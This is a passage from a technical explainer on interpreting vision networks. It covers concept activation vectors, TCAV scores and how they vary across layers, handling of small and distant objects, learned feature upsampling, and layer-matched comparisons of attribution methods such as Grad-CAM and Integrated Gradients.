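If near and distant cars form separate groups, a single vector for "car" might work poorly at some distances. Schwalbe tested this for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG-16 and Mask R-CNN. COCO marks the joints of many people, and Schwalbe used the distances between them to estimate each person's full height in pixels, assuming standard body proportions. People whose height was 0.2 to 0.38 of the image counted as far, 0.38 to 0.71 as middle and 0.71 to 1.33 as close.

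In the first test, Schwalbe fitted each vector to people of all sizes and scored it separately on each size group. In all three networks, the scores differed no more than expected from how IoU penalises errors on small objects. In the second test, which covered only AlexNet and VGG-16, Schwalbe fitted vectors to one size group at a time. These sometimes did worse on their own group than the general vector fitted to all sizes, although they also had fewer training examples. In the best-scoring layers, their cosine similarity to the general vector was above 0.7, and the far group deviated the most.

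Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly invariant to size. That is reasonable for the sizes tested, but the people in the "far" group were not very far away, because Schwalbe discarded very small people. With the camera from the opening example and a 640-pixel image, the group would stand 7 to 13 m away. The pedestrian at 70 m takes up less than 0.04 of the image's height, a fifth of the smallest height in the test. The body parts were small, however. Schwalbe drew them as lines or dots with a width of 0.025 times the person's height, which is 2 to 4 pixels for the far group in Mask R-CNN's 400-pixel images.

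The result is also compatible with separate groups of LoCEs. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 point in broadly similar directions, but about half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other. One probe fitted to all sizes is therefore a good starting point. If its detection rate drops for distant objects, fitting a second probe only to those objects will show whether a different vector helps.

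An earlier experiment shows that a layer can represent size explicitly. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, read a late layer of InceptionV3. They defined an object's scale as

r = √(box area / image area)

and fitted a linear regression for r to the averaged activations of 220 albatross photographs. On new albatross photographs it explained 84% of the variance in scale. A version restricted to about 40 of the 1,280 channels did equally well, and it explained 75% for kites (the birds) and 56% for racing cars. The unrestricted version explained only 9% for racing cars, so much of what it had learned was specific to albatrosses.

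Averaging explains some of this, since a larger object fills more cells and raises the mean of any channel that responds to it. But different channels respond to birds and cars, so Andrearczyk and colleagues argue that an effect of averaging alone would not carry over from one to the other. They also cite their earlier finding that networks become invariant to scale only in the final layers. This suggests that the group of distant cars may be missing because the classifiers' last layers still represent distant cars, but in the same way as middle-distance ones. Clustering the LoCEs from earlier layers of the same classifiers would test this.

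### Larger inputs, crops and smaller patches

The most direct remedy is to give the network more pixels. For a convolutional network, computation grows with the number of pixels, so going from 224 to 640 pixels multiplies it by about 8. For a vision transformer, the cost of attention grows with the square of the number of patches. The table compares several options for a 640 × 640 photograph and a ViT with 16-pixel patches, leaving out the class token:

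| Option | Patches | Attention comparisons (relative) | Height of the distant figure, in grid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 224 | 196 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep at 640 | 1,600 | 67 | 1.5 |
| Cut into nine tiles of 224 | 1,764 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Shrink to 224, patches of 8 pixels | 784 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Shrink to 224, a 16-pixel patch every 8 pixels | 729 | 14 | 1.1 |

The two options with finer patches give the figure more patches but no more detail, because shrinking has already reduced it to 8.5 pixels. Patches of 8 pixels also require a network trained with them. Overlapping 16-pixel patches work with an existing network, but Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) warn in *AnyUp* that overlapping patches and larger inputs both need a lot of computation and can produce activations unlike those the network had in training. A probe fitted at 224 pixels therefore needs refitting at 640.

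Tiles keep each input at its usual size and preserve detail with a moderate increase in computation. However, each tile excludes the rest of the scene, and an object on a seam gets cut, so neighbouring tiles should overlap by at least the size of the target. The nine tiles in the table overlap by only 16 pixels, too little for a figure 24 pixels high. If the object's location is known, a crop around it can also be enlarged. Enlarging a 64-pixel crop to 224 pixels makes the distant pedestrian 85 pixels high, the same as the near one, though blurrier. Negative examples should be cropped and enlarged the same way, or the probe may learn to recognise the blur.

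### Earlier layers and feature pyramids

An earlier layer gives a finer grid and takes no extra computation to read, but the concept may be harder to read there. In DETR, vectors fitted to single photographs reached a mean IoU on those same photographs of 0.75 at the third stage of the ResNet-50 (stride 16) and 0.68 at the second encoder block (stride 32). A single Net2Vec vector per concept did better at the later layer, with 0.56 against 0.45 at the earlier one. The earlier layer therefore had an advantage only when a separate vector was fitted to each photograph. It also had 1,024 channels, against 256 at the later layer, which helps such a fit.

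Schwalbe, too, generally got the best results for body parts from later, coarser layers, even though the masks were only a few pixels wide. A finer grid is therefore not enough reason to choose an early layer, though neither result shows which layer is best for objects as small as the distant pedestrian.

A feature pyramid is meant to combine the advantages of early and late layers. It enlarges a deep, coarse map and merges it with a finer map from earlier in the network. Many detectors do this in their neck. In YOLOv5, single-photograph vectors reached a mean IoU of 0.54 on COCO at the end of the backbone and 0.67 at the first such merging point in the neck. The score also rose on the capybara photographs, from 0.78 to 0.87, so better resolution for small objects was probably not the only benefit. These detectors already produce merged maps, but a plain classifier would need new layers trained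 to produce them.

### Learned upsampling

Another approach keeps the network and enlarges its activation map with a second, trained network. FeatUp, LoftUp, JAFAR and AnyUp are recent methods of this kind. JAFAR and AnyUp compute the vector for each output pixel as a weighted average of coarse vectors:

z(pixel) = Σᵢ aᵢ zᵢ, with aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ aᵢ = 1

The weights aᵢ come from an attention step that compares the pixel's surroundings in the original photograph with the coarse cells. AnyUp uses only cells near the pixel, because Wimmer and colleagues found that JAFAR sometimes drew on distant, unrelated parts of the image. Three of the methods need retraining for every new vision network, while AnyUp can process maps from networks it was not trained on.

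Wimmer and colleagues tested the methods on DINOv2's smallest model, with 448-pixel images and a 32 × 32 grid. They enlarged the map to full resolution and fitted a linear probe that assigns a class to each pixel. The table shows the mean IoU over classes, in percent:

| Upsampling | COCO-Stuff | PASCAL VOC | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 59.5 | 81.4 | 40.5 |
| FeatUp | 62.0 | 83.4 | 42.2 |
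| LoftUp | 62.2 | 83.7 | 42.0 |
| JAFAR | 61.8 | 84.4 | 42.1 |
| AnyUp | 62.2 | 84.0 | 42.4 |

The learned methods beat interpolation by 1.5 to 2.9 points and were within a point of one another. These are averages over objects of all sizes, and large objects usually contribute most of the pixels. The gains may come largely from cleaner edges on large objects, so they are weak evidence that the methods help with distant pedestrians.

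The formula shows what this kind of upsampling can do for a small object. Applying a probe to the new vector gives

w · z(pixel) + b = Σᵢ aᵢ (w · zᵢ + b)

which is a weighted average of the probe's scores in the coarse cells. No pixel can score higher than the best cell it draws on. If the pedestrian has left no trace in any cell, upsampling can't bring it back. If the pedestrian's cell scores −0.45 and the road around it −1.5, as in the earlier example, the upsampler can use the photograph to give the higher score only to the pixels of the figure. With a threshold of −1, the mask would then have the right outline. The lamp post that scores −0.45 would still be a false alarm.

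A learned upsampler uses the original photograph, so a sharp mask doesn't show that the layer itself contains the outline. Bilinear interpolation is therefore better for measuring and comparing layers, while learned upsampling is better for producing a good mask. Upsampling also takes a lot of memory. With 384 channels, the full-resolution map of one 448-pixel image takes about 300 megabytes, compared with 1.6 for the coarse map.

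### Separating object size, input size and layer

When a probe misses distant cars, the cause could be too few pixels, too coarse a grid, an unsuitable layer, or training on larger objects. These usually change together, but an analyst can separate them by preparing the same photograph in five ways. The numbers are for an object 24 pixels high in a 640-pixel image:

| Version | Height at the input | Pixels of real detail | Cells at stride 32 | Share of image height |
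|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 24 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Shrunk to 224 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Shrunk to 224, then enlarged to 640 | 24 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Crop of 224 pixels | 24 | 24 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Same crop, enlarged to 640 | 69 | 24 | 2.2 | 11% |

The original image and the version that was shrunk and enlarged again differ only in detail, so if the probe does worse on the re-enlarged version, the lost detail matters. The shrunk and re-enlarged versions contain the same detail, so any difference in the probe's performance between them comes from the size at which the object enters the network. Comparing the two crops also tests the effect of size, but without any loss of detail. If the probe does better on the unenlarged crop than on the original, the cause is probably the object's surroundings or its share of the image.

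To vary object size as well, the analyst can paste the same car into the same street scenes at heights of 12, 24, 48 and 96 pixels, and keep a copy of each scene without the car. At a stride of 32, the result depends on where the car falls on the grid, so each size needs several random positions. The sweep then covers every combination of object size, image version and layer. For each one, three measurements correspond to the three losses:

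1. Fit a probe to cars of this size and check whether its highest cell score separates scenes with the car from the copies without it. If it fails, and a small nonlinear probe fails too, the car probably has too little effect on the activations.
2. Compare this probe with one fitted to large cars, using other small objects, such as bins or signs, as negatives. If only the probe fitted to small cars works, small cars need their own vector or threshold. If both confuse cars with bins, the layer mixes them in a way that a linear probe can't undo.
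3. Where detection works, compare the IoU with the limit for that stride and size. A low IoU close to the limit calls for a finer grid or learned upsampling. A low IoU far below it suggests a problem with the probe or the layer.

Pasting and rescaling can leave artefacts in the image. Andrearczyk and colleagues avoided rescaled images because rescaling artefacts can correlate strongly with the activations. A useful control is to paste in a different kind of object, such as a bush, rescaled in the same way. The analyst should then repeat the main comparison on unedited photographs, grouped by how large the cars appear.

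## Choosing a layer for concept-based explanations of a prediction

The layer where "striped" is easiest to read may hold information that the rest of the network doesn't use. To explain why a classifier called a photograph "zebra", an analyst needs to know whether changing "striped" at a given layer would change the zebra score, and probe accuracy doesn't measure that.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues measure the effect on the output with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Let a be the activations of one layer for an image x, and let v be the CAV at that layer, scaled to length 1. The rest of the network is a function hₖ that turns a into the score for class k, before any conversion to probabilities. A small step ε along v changes this score to approximately

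hₖ(a + εv) ≈ hₖ(a) + ε ∇hₖ(a) · v

Subtracting hₖ(a), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a) · v

A positive S means that the zebra score rises when the activations become slightly more like those of striped images. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this happens:

TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

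If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if S were +0.001 for those 80 and −5 for the other 20, because only the sign counts. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the size of S.

Any vector produces a TCAV score, even one that separates two random sets of images. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each CAV, typically 500 times, with new random negatives each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras at one layer.

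### A readable concept with no effect

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, a₁, is 1 if the image shows a wheel and 0 otherwise, and a₂ does the same for headlamps. The rest of the network computes the score for "car" as h = 3a₂. A probe can read "wheel" from a₁ with 100% accuracy, but the gradient of h is (0, 3), so the vector (1, 0) gives S = 0 for every image. In practice, random differences between the negatives tilt the vector a little:

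| Probe vector | S for every image | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.999, 0.04) | +0.12 | 1 |
| (0.999, −0.04) | −0.12 | 0 |

The exact vector gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the class score in every image. If the vectors tilt in each direction equally often, the average score is 0.5 and the significance test correctly shows no effect. But if the photographs with wheels also show headlamps more often than the negatives do, a probe with a weight penalty puts some positive weight on a₂ in every run. "Wheel" then scores 1 every time and passes the test, although a₁ has no effect on the output.

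Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, observed something similar in a network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset whose images each contain four objects of controlled shape, colour and texture. In one version, only triangles could be red, and "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on shape and texture. They think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. But every red striped object in this version is a triangle, so a network could use colour as a shortcut without making errors. A picture of a red striped square, which never occurred in training, would be a better test.

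When a vision transformer classifies from the class token alone, the patch vectors output by the last block don't affect the class score. The derivative of the score along any concept direction in those vectors is therefore exactly zero, however accurate the probe.

### What it means for two layers to represent the same concept

Nicolson and colleagues give a strict definition. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of one layer into the activations a₂ of a later layer. Concept vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every image,

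f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Adding the concept at the earlier layer then has exactly the same consequences as adding it at the later one. Since a₂ = f(a₁), the difference f(a₁ + v₁) − f(a₁) has to be the same vector for every possible a₁. Differentiating with respect to a₁ gives f′(a₁ + v₁) = f′(a₁), so the slope of f must repeat with period v₁. It follows that

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where g repeats with period v₁ and M is a nonzero matrix. A purely linear f meets this condition, with v₂ = Mv₁. A step that sets negative values to zero doesn't. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 changes nothing.

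Exact consistency is therefore almost impossible in a real network, so the size of the mismatch matters more than whether there is one. Nicolson and colleagues measured it as the length of f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂), with v₁ and v₂ each usually scaled to 1% of the average activation length at their layer. For "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CAVs from two layers had a smaller error than CAVs fitted to random images, so they had something in common. Adjusting v₂ to minimize the error reduced it further, but not to zero. The adjusted vector is roughly the average change that v₁ causes at the later layer, so the remaining error shows how much that change varies between images.

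The ordinary CAV's larger error has another cause. The later probe looks for the direction that best separates the concept images from the others, which need not be the direction in which v₁ moves the later activations. The chain rule shows what this does to TCAV. Let J be the matrix of f's derivatives for one image, and let q be the gradient of the class score at the later layer. The derivatives at the two layers are

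S₁ = q · (Jv₁) and S₂ = q · v₂

With q = (1, 2), Jv₁ = (3, −2) and v₂ = (3, 1), S₁ is −1 and S₂ is +5. The vectors Jv₁ and v₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.61, yet S₁ and S₂ have opposite signs at the two layers for the same image. If v₂ equalled Jv₁, S₁ and S₂ would be equal.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs at different layers capture different components of a concept. For each layer, they generated images that strongly match that layer's CAV for "car". The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars.

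### How often the scores conflict

In the network trained on Elements, probes for shapes had an accuracy above 93% at every layer analysed. But for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score suggested that crosses raise the class score at one layer and lower it at the next. A cross takes up one of the image's four places, so it should make a red square slightly less likely, if it matters at all. The TCAV score at the earlier layer therefore probably indicated the wrong direction.

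In the ResNet-50, the probe for "striped" had an accuracy above 96% at every layer tested. Stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" when measured at the second-to-last residual block, but to have no effect when measured at earlier layers. The leopard result is odd because leopards have spots. The vector from the later block may represent patterned fur in general, or the network may respond to stripes in a way that doesn't match how people tell the animals apart.

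To find out how common conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues took the layers with significant scores for each pair of concept and class, and calculated the share p that scored above the average for random CAVs. Their measure of agreement is |2p − 1|, which is 1 if all these layers agree and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
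| Mean agreement | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Pairs with agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet results cover the eight residual blocks before the last. An agreement of 0.87 means that, on average, about 93% of the layers agree with the majority, whereas eight coin flips would give only 0.27. A layer picked at random from these blocks will therefore usually give the majority result. But for one pair in seven, at least a quarter of the layers with significant scores disagree with the rest. The measure also leaves out insignificant scores, so it misses cases like the tiger, where one layer shows an effect and others show none.

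### Why TCAV fails after the last nonlinearity

In a ResNet-50, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last 7 × 7 map. The score for class k is

hₖ(a) = bₖ + Σ_c W_kc · (1/49) Σᵢⱼ a_cij

so its derivative with respect to any activation in channel c is W_kc/49, whatever the image shows. S is then the same number for every zebra photograph, and the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over 30 refitted CAVs gives values in between, but they show how often the refitted vector lands on the positive side, and nothing about how many zebras respond to stripes. Nicolson and colleagues therefore leave out the final convolutional layer of both networks.

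The layer is still useful if the analyst reports the size of S instead. No nonlinearity follows the layer, so a step of length t along v changes the class score by exactly tS, and comparing S with its values for random vectors is meaningful. Taking the gradient of the class probability would make S vary between images again, but the probability depends on the scores of all classes, so a concept could raise it just by lowering another class's score.

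### Explaining one box of a detector

A detector has no single score for "car", so the gradient has to start from one particular box. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, fit CAVs as usual and then compute

S_b(x) = ∇h_b,k(a) · v

where h_b,k is the score for class k in box b. Some detectors also give each box an objectness score for whether it contains any object at all, and the gradient can start there instead. Mikriukov and colleagues used only class scores in their experiments.

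The choice of score matters most for missed objects. YOLOv5 multiplies the class score by the objectness to get a box's confidence. Suppose the box around a distant car has a class score of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.1, and the detector discards boxes with a confidence below 0.25. The confidence is 0.09, and even a perfect class score would raise it only to 0.10. The car is therefore missing from the output because of the box's low objectness, which an explanation of the class score would not reveal.

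When a detector misses an object, it has usually computed a box for it but discarded that box, either because its confidence was low or because it overlapped a better box. Mikriukov and colleagues search the unfiltered boxes for the one with the highest IoU with the region the user marked, and start the gradient from that box.

Not every layer can affect every box. YOLOv5 predicts boxes from three maps in its neck, at strides of 8, 16 and 32, and computes each coarser map partly from the finer one before it. This leads to the following paths:

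| Box comes from | Stride-8 map affects it | Stride-16 map affects it | Stride-32 map affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride-8 map | yes | no | no |
| Stride-16 map | yes | yes | no |
| Stride-32 map | yes | yes | yes |

Small objects usually get their boxes from the stride-8 map. If an analyst reads "wheel" from the stride-16 map and finds no effect on a distant car's box, the result doesn't show whether the detector uses wheels, because no path connects that map to the box. The backbone layers that feed the neck affect the boxes from all three maps, so they are safer for comparing small and large objects. Mikriukov and colleagues also found that gradients were less stable in shallow layers, and they advise smoothing the gradients there.

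### Four responses to disagreement between layers

| Response | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Agreement between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every layer | Nobody can pick the layer with the preferred answer | Which layer to believe | Found, if it exists |
| Require a minimum probe accuracy | Drops vectors that barely separate the concept | Conflicts between accurate probes | Found, if it exists |
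| Combine layers | Uses information that one layer lacks | Whether the output depends on it | Neither found nor imposed |
| Align vectors across layers | Gives similar scores at every layer | Whether those scores are right | Imposed by training |

Nicolson and colleagues recommend reporting several layers, and they tried this on a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Results at one layer suggested that rulers in the picture raise the melanoma score, while results at another suggested that they lower it, although the probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers. One of the two layers was the final block, which they skip on ImageNet, so the way TCAV works at that block may have contributed to the conflict.

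Agreement between layers isn't enough either. In the same experiment, many medical concepts had consistent scores across layers, but their probes were only 50% to 65% accurate with random negatives. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were images labelled as free of the concept. However, the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often more similar to each other than to the vectors for any other concept. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores.

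A minimum accuracy would have excluded all these medical probes. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues focused on CAVs with at least 90% test accuracy, which ruled out an early layer of the Elements network. But the conflicts over crosses and stripes arose between probes that easily met the accuracy threshold. How hard a threshold is to meet also depends on the negative examples, because stripes are easier to distinguish from random images than from zigzags.

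Combining layers avoids having to choose one. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) fitted a segmentation vector to each object at several layers and joined the vectors end to end in *GCPV*, the first version of the LoCE study. They then clustered the joined vectors from YOLOv5 for several kinds of animal and vehicle. Going from one layer to three raised cluster purity from 0.87 to 0.90 with their looser clustering rule and from 0.88 to 0.91 with the stricter one. When they assigned new objects to the concept of the nearest cluster, the F1 score rose from 0.891 to 0.907 with the looser rule, but this gain was smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.03 across repeated runs.

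These gains are in how well the vectors group objects. The experiments didn't test whether the vectors affect detections, and they excluded objects that cover less than 2.5% of the image, or about 88 × 88 pixels of a 640 × 480 photograph. Using a joined vector in TCAV would also count some of the concept's effect twice, because a step along the earlier layer's part already changes the later layer's activations.

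Alignment changes the vectors themselves. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) starts with ordinary CAVs and compresses those from every layer to the same number of dimensions. It trains one network to bring a concept's vectors from different layers closer together and to separate them from vectors fitted to random images. A second network merges the concept's vectors into one global vector, which a decoder for each layer converts back into a vector that TCAV can use.

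The merging network's training loss includes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, so agreement is part of what it learns to produce. Vectors that scored 0.5 everywhere would satisfy that part of the loss perfectly. A second part, with a third of the weight, keeps the new vectors close to the aligned ones. The table shows the mean TCAV score for zebras across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets:

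| Network | Concept | Ordinary CAVs | Aligned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.02) |

The smaller deviations show that the training worked, but not that the scores are more accurate. He and colleagues count "zigzagged" as irrelevant to zebras, yet in MobileNetV2 it scores slightly higher than "striped" both before and after alignment. Alignment can also hide real differences between layers. Kim and colleagues found that stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers of GoogLeNet, while another concept's influence on another class grew towards the output.

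He and colleagues provide better evidence. They altered the "dotted" concept images so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those of striped images. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the aligned score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. This one case suggests that alignment can limit the effect of a bad vector at a single layer.

### From a readable layer to a tested explanation

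A derivative describes only very small changes. Suppose the score is h = 2 · max(0, a − 1) and an image has a = 0.5. The derivative is zero, but raising a by 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. Mikriukov and colleagues describe Pfau and colleagues' method, which averages the output's change over steps of several sizes along the CAV. An analyst can use such steps to test directly whether the output depends on the concept, and use probe accuracy only to decide which layers to test.

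1. Choose the output to explain. For a classifier this is a class score. For a detector it is the class score, objectness or confidence of one box. List only layers with a path to that output.
2. Fit a probe at each of these layers, using negatives that share the concept's usual background. Keep the layers that reach an accuracy fixed in advance, such as 90%, on new images. Compare the CAV with those of related concepts, because a high similarity means that a later effect could belong to either.
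3. Compute S at every remaining layer and report its size as well as the TCAV score. After the last nonlinearity, report only the size. Do the same for CAVs fitted to random images.
4. Change the activations and run the rest of the network. To add the concept, step along v by 1%, 3% and 10% of the layer's average activation length. To remove it, use a′ = a − (v · a − m)v, where m is the average of v · a over images without the concept. This gives the image a typical concept-free reading while leaving all perpendicular directions unchanged. For a detector, change only the cells that cover the object.
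5. Repeat the changes with steps of the same length along random CAVs and the CAVs of related concepts. The concept has passed the test at this layer if its own vector changes the output clearly more than these do, on images that played no part in fitting the probe.
6. If several layers pass with the same sign, use the one with the most reliable effect for the explanation and report the others beside it. If the signs conflict, edit the photograph itself, for example by painting over the stripes, and see how the output changes. The result doesn't depend on any choice of layer.

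Kim and colleagues used a test of the last kind to check TCAV. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the pictures, and replaced the correct captions with random words at a different rate for each network. They then measured how much each network relied on the image by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure. For cabs, the image mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, both the image's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable.

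If a layer fails the test in step 5, the network may still use the concept. In the example with h = 3a₂, suppose that a₂ marks wheels, as a₁ does, instead of headlamps. A probe could read "wheel" from a₁ alone, and changing a₁ would not affect the class score, even though the score depends entirely on wheels. The analyst can check for this by fitting a new probe after removing the concept. If the new probe still detects "wheel", the layer holds a second copy, and the analyst should remove both copies before concluding that the output doesn't depend on the concept at that layer.

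## Comparing explanation methods at the same layer

Most attribution methods have a default layer. Grad-CAM usually scores the cells of the last convolutional map, while Integrated Gradients usually scores the pixels. Comparing them at default settings therefore changes both the method and the layer, so if Grad-CAM is better at picking out the zebra in a photograph, either could be the reason.

The scores in this table are invented. They stand for the share of a method's positive attribution that falls on the right object:

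| Method | Last convolutional layer | Input pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 (default) | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 0.31 (default) |

Grad-CAM leads Integrated Gradients by 0.49 at the default settings. When both are applied at the last layer, it leads by only 0.02, and when both are applied at the input, it falls behind. Applying Integrated Gradients at the input instead of the last layer accounts for 0.47 of the 0.49 lead.

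### Applying any method at any layer

Let a be the activation map of some layer and h the class score that the rest of the network computes from it. Let g_cij be the derivative of h with respect to channel c in cell (i, j). Three common methods score the cell as follows:

| Method | Score of cell (i, j) |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | Σ_c a_cij · g_cij |
| Integrated Gradients | Σ_c a_cij · (average of g_cij as the activations grow from zero to a) |
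| Grad-CAM | max(0, Σ_c a_cij · ḡ_c), where ḡ_c is the average of g_cij over all cells |

None of these formulas requires a particular layer. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, made this explicit by splitting the network into two parts:

f_full(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

They treat f_pre as fixed preprocessing and apply the attribution method only to f_explain. With Integrated Gradients at the pixels, f_pre does nothing and f_explain is the whole network. With Grad-CAM at its usual layer, f_pre contains all the convolutional layers and f_explain contains only the classification head, so Grad-CAM has a much easier task by default.

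In a ResNet, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have to agree at the last layer. The gradient g_cij is the same there in every cell and for every image, which is also why TCAV fails. Averaging the gradient along a path or over the grid therefore changes nothing, so Integrated Gradients equals Input×Gradient, and Grad-CAM gives the same map with the negative values set to zero. A test that counts only positive attribution gives the same result for all three. In VGG networks, further nonlinear layers follow the last convolutional map, so agreement there is an empirical finding.

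### The grid test and its disconnected version

The 2022 study tested the methods on two classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended it to seven convolutional classifiers and added another family of methods. Newer designs have replaced these networks, but the evaluation can still serve as a template.

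The basic test, called the grid pointing game or GridPG, joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, 448 pixels wide. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They asked each method to explain the score for one of the four classes and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the grid by bilinear interpolation. The localisation score is

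L = (positive attribution inside the target photograph) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

If the target receives 6 of the 10 units of attribution, L is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25.

A method can get a low score even when its map is accurate. In one grid, two of the photographs showed different breeds of dog, and features of the second dog affected the network's score for the first dog's breed. A map that highlighted both dogs therefore correctly showed what affected that score.

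To rule this out, the study introduced a version called DiFull, which runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head. The other three photographs then can't influence the target's class score, so any attribution they receive is an error. DiFull also repeats the target's class in the opposite corner, which exposes methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

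Grad-CAM fails this test because it averages the derivatives over the grid. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 in both zebra photographs and 0 elsewhere, and its derivative is 1 in the target photograph and 0 in the other three. Input×Gradient gives the target 4 and the second zebra 0, so it scores 1. Grad-CAM averages the derivative to 0.25 and gives both zebras 1, so it scores 0.5. Rao and colleagues found this pattern in practice. LayerCAM, a variant that keeps a separate derivative for each cell, didn't have this problem.

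Passing DiFull is only a minimum requirement. Methods based on local derivatives pass it almost automatically, since the derivative for a disconnected photograph is zero. The test also doesn't check whether the attribution inside the target photograph is correct.

### What changed when the layers matched

Rao and colleagues applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, a scheme they call ML-Att, and then added the layers in between. On GridPG, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did poorly at the input, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the target as inside it. Both improved steadily with depth and came close to Grad-CAM at the last layer. For the ResNets, this is expected from the algebra above. The VGG19 result is more informative because the methods could have differed there.

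Grad-CAM localised poorly everywhere except near the last layer. At the pixels, it has three weights, one for each colour channel, so any two pixels of the same colour get the same score. In VGG19, its median localisation score at the input was below 0.25, the score of a uniform map. In early convolutional layers, a channel that detects edges responds in all four photographs, and a single weight for the whole channel can't separate the photographs.

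The extended study also included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. How well LRP localised depended on the rule used to divide the shares. One family of rules has a parameter γ that gives positive contributions extra weight. Localisation was poor with γ at 0.01 or below, particularly at the input, but good at every depth with γ at 0.25 or with a rule that ignores negative contributions.

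Rao and colleagues think the successful rules work by preserving the last layer's signs all the way back to the pixels. If so, a good map at the input mostly repeats the last layer's localisation and leaves out the negative contributions in between.

Ignoring negative contributions also makes the result depend on how the network is implemented. Suppose the target contributes 2 to a score. Adding one unit that contributes +98 from a disconnected photograph and another that contributes −98 leaves the score at 2, but a rule that follows only positive contributions gives the disconnected photograph 98% of the attribution. Rao and colleagues built a network like this without changing its outputs, and nearly all the attribution moved to photographs that couldn't affect the score.

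These results don't show that the last layer is the best place to explain a prediction. A map computed there covers only the classification head, and its cells have wide receptive fields, so a high score in one cell doesn't prove that the pixels beneath it mattered. A map computed at the input pixels covers the whole network but is often too noisy to use. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and coarseness and leave the choice to the user.

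### Smoothing the map at the input

Part of the poor performance at the input comes from noise that averaging can remove. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps with a Gaussian kernel that was K pixels wide and had a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG19 with K = 257, smoothed Integrated Gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, although it explained the entire network.

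A simple example shows why blurring can raise the localisation score so much. Suppose the true attribution per pixel is +0.1 in the target photograph and −0.1 in the other three, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The score, L, counts only positive values, and nearly half the pixels outside the target are positive by chance, so L is about 0.30. Averaging over blocks of 20 × 20 pixels cuts the noise to 0.05 and raises L to 0.99. The signal was already present in the unsmoothed map, but noise kept the score low.

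Smoothing also made the method succeed and fail on the same pictures as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM at the last layer and those of each method at the input:

| Method and network | No smoothing | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
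| Input×Gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
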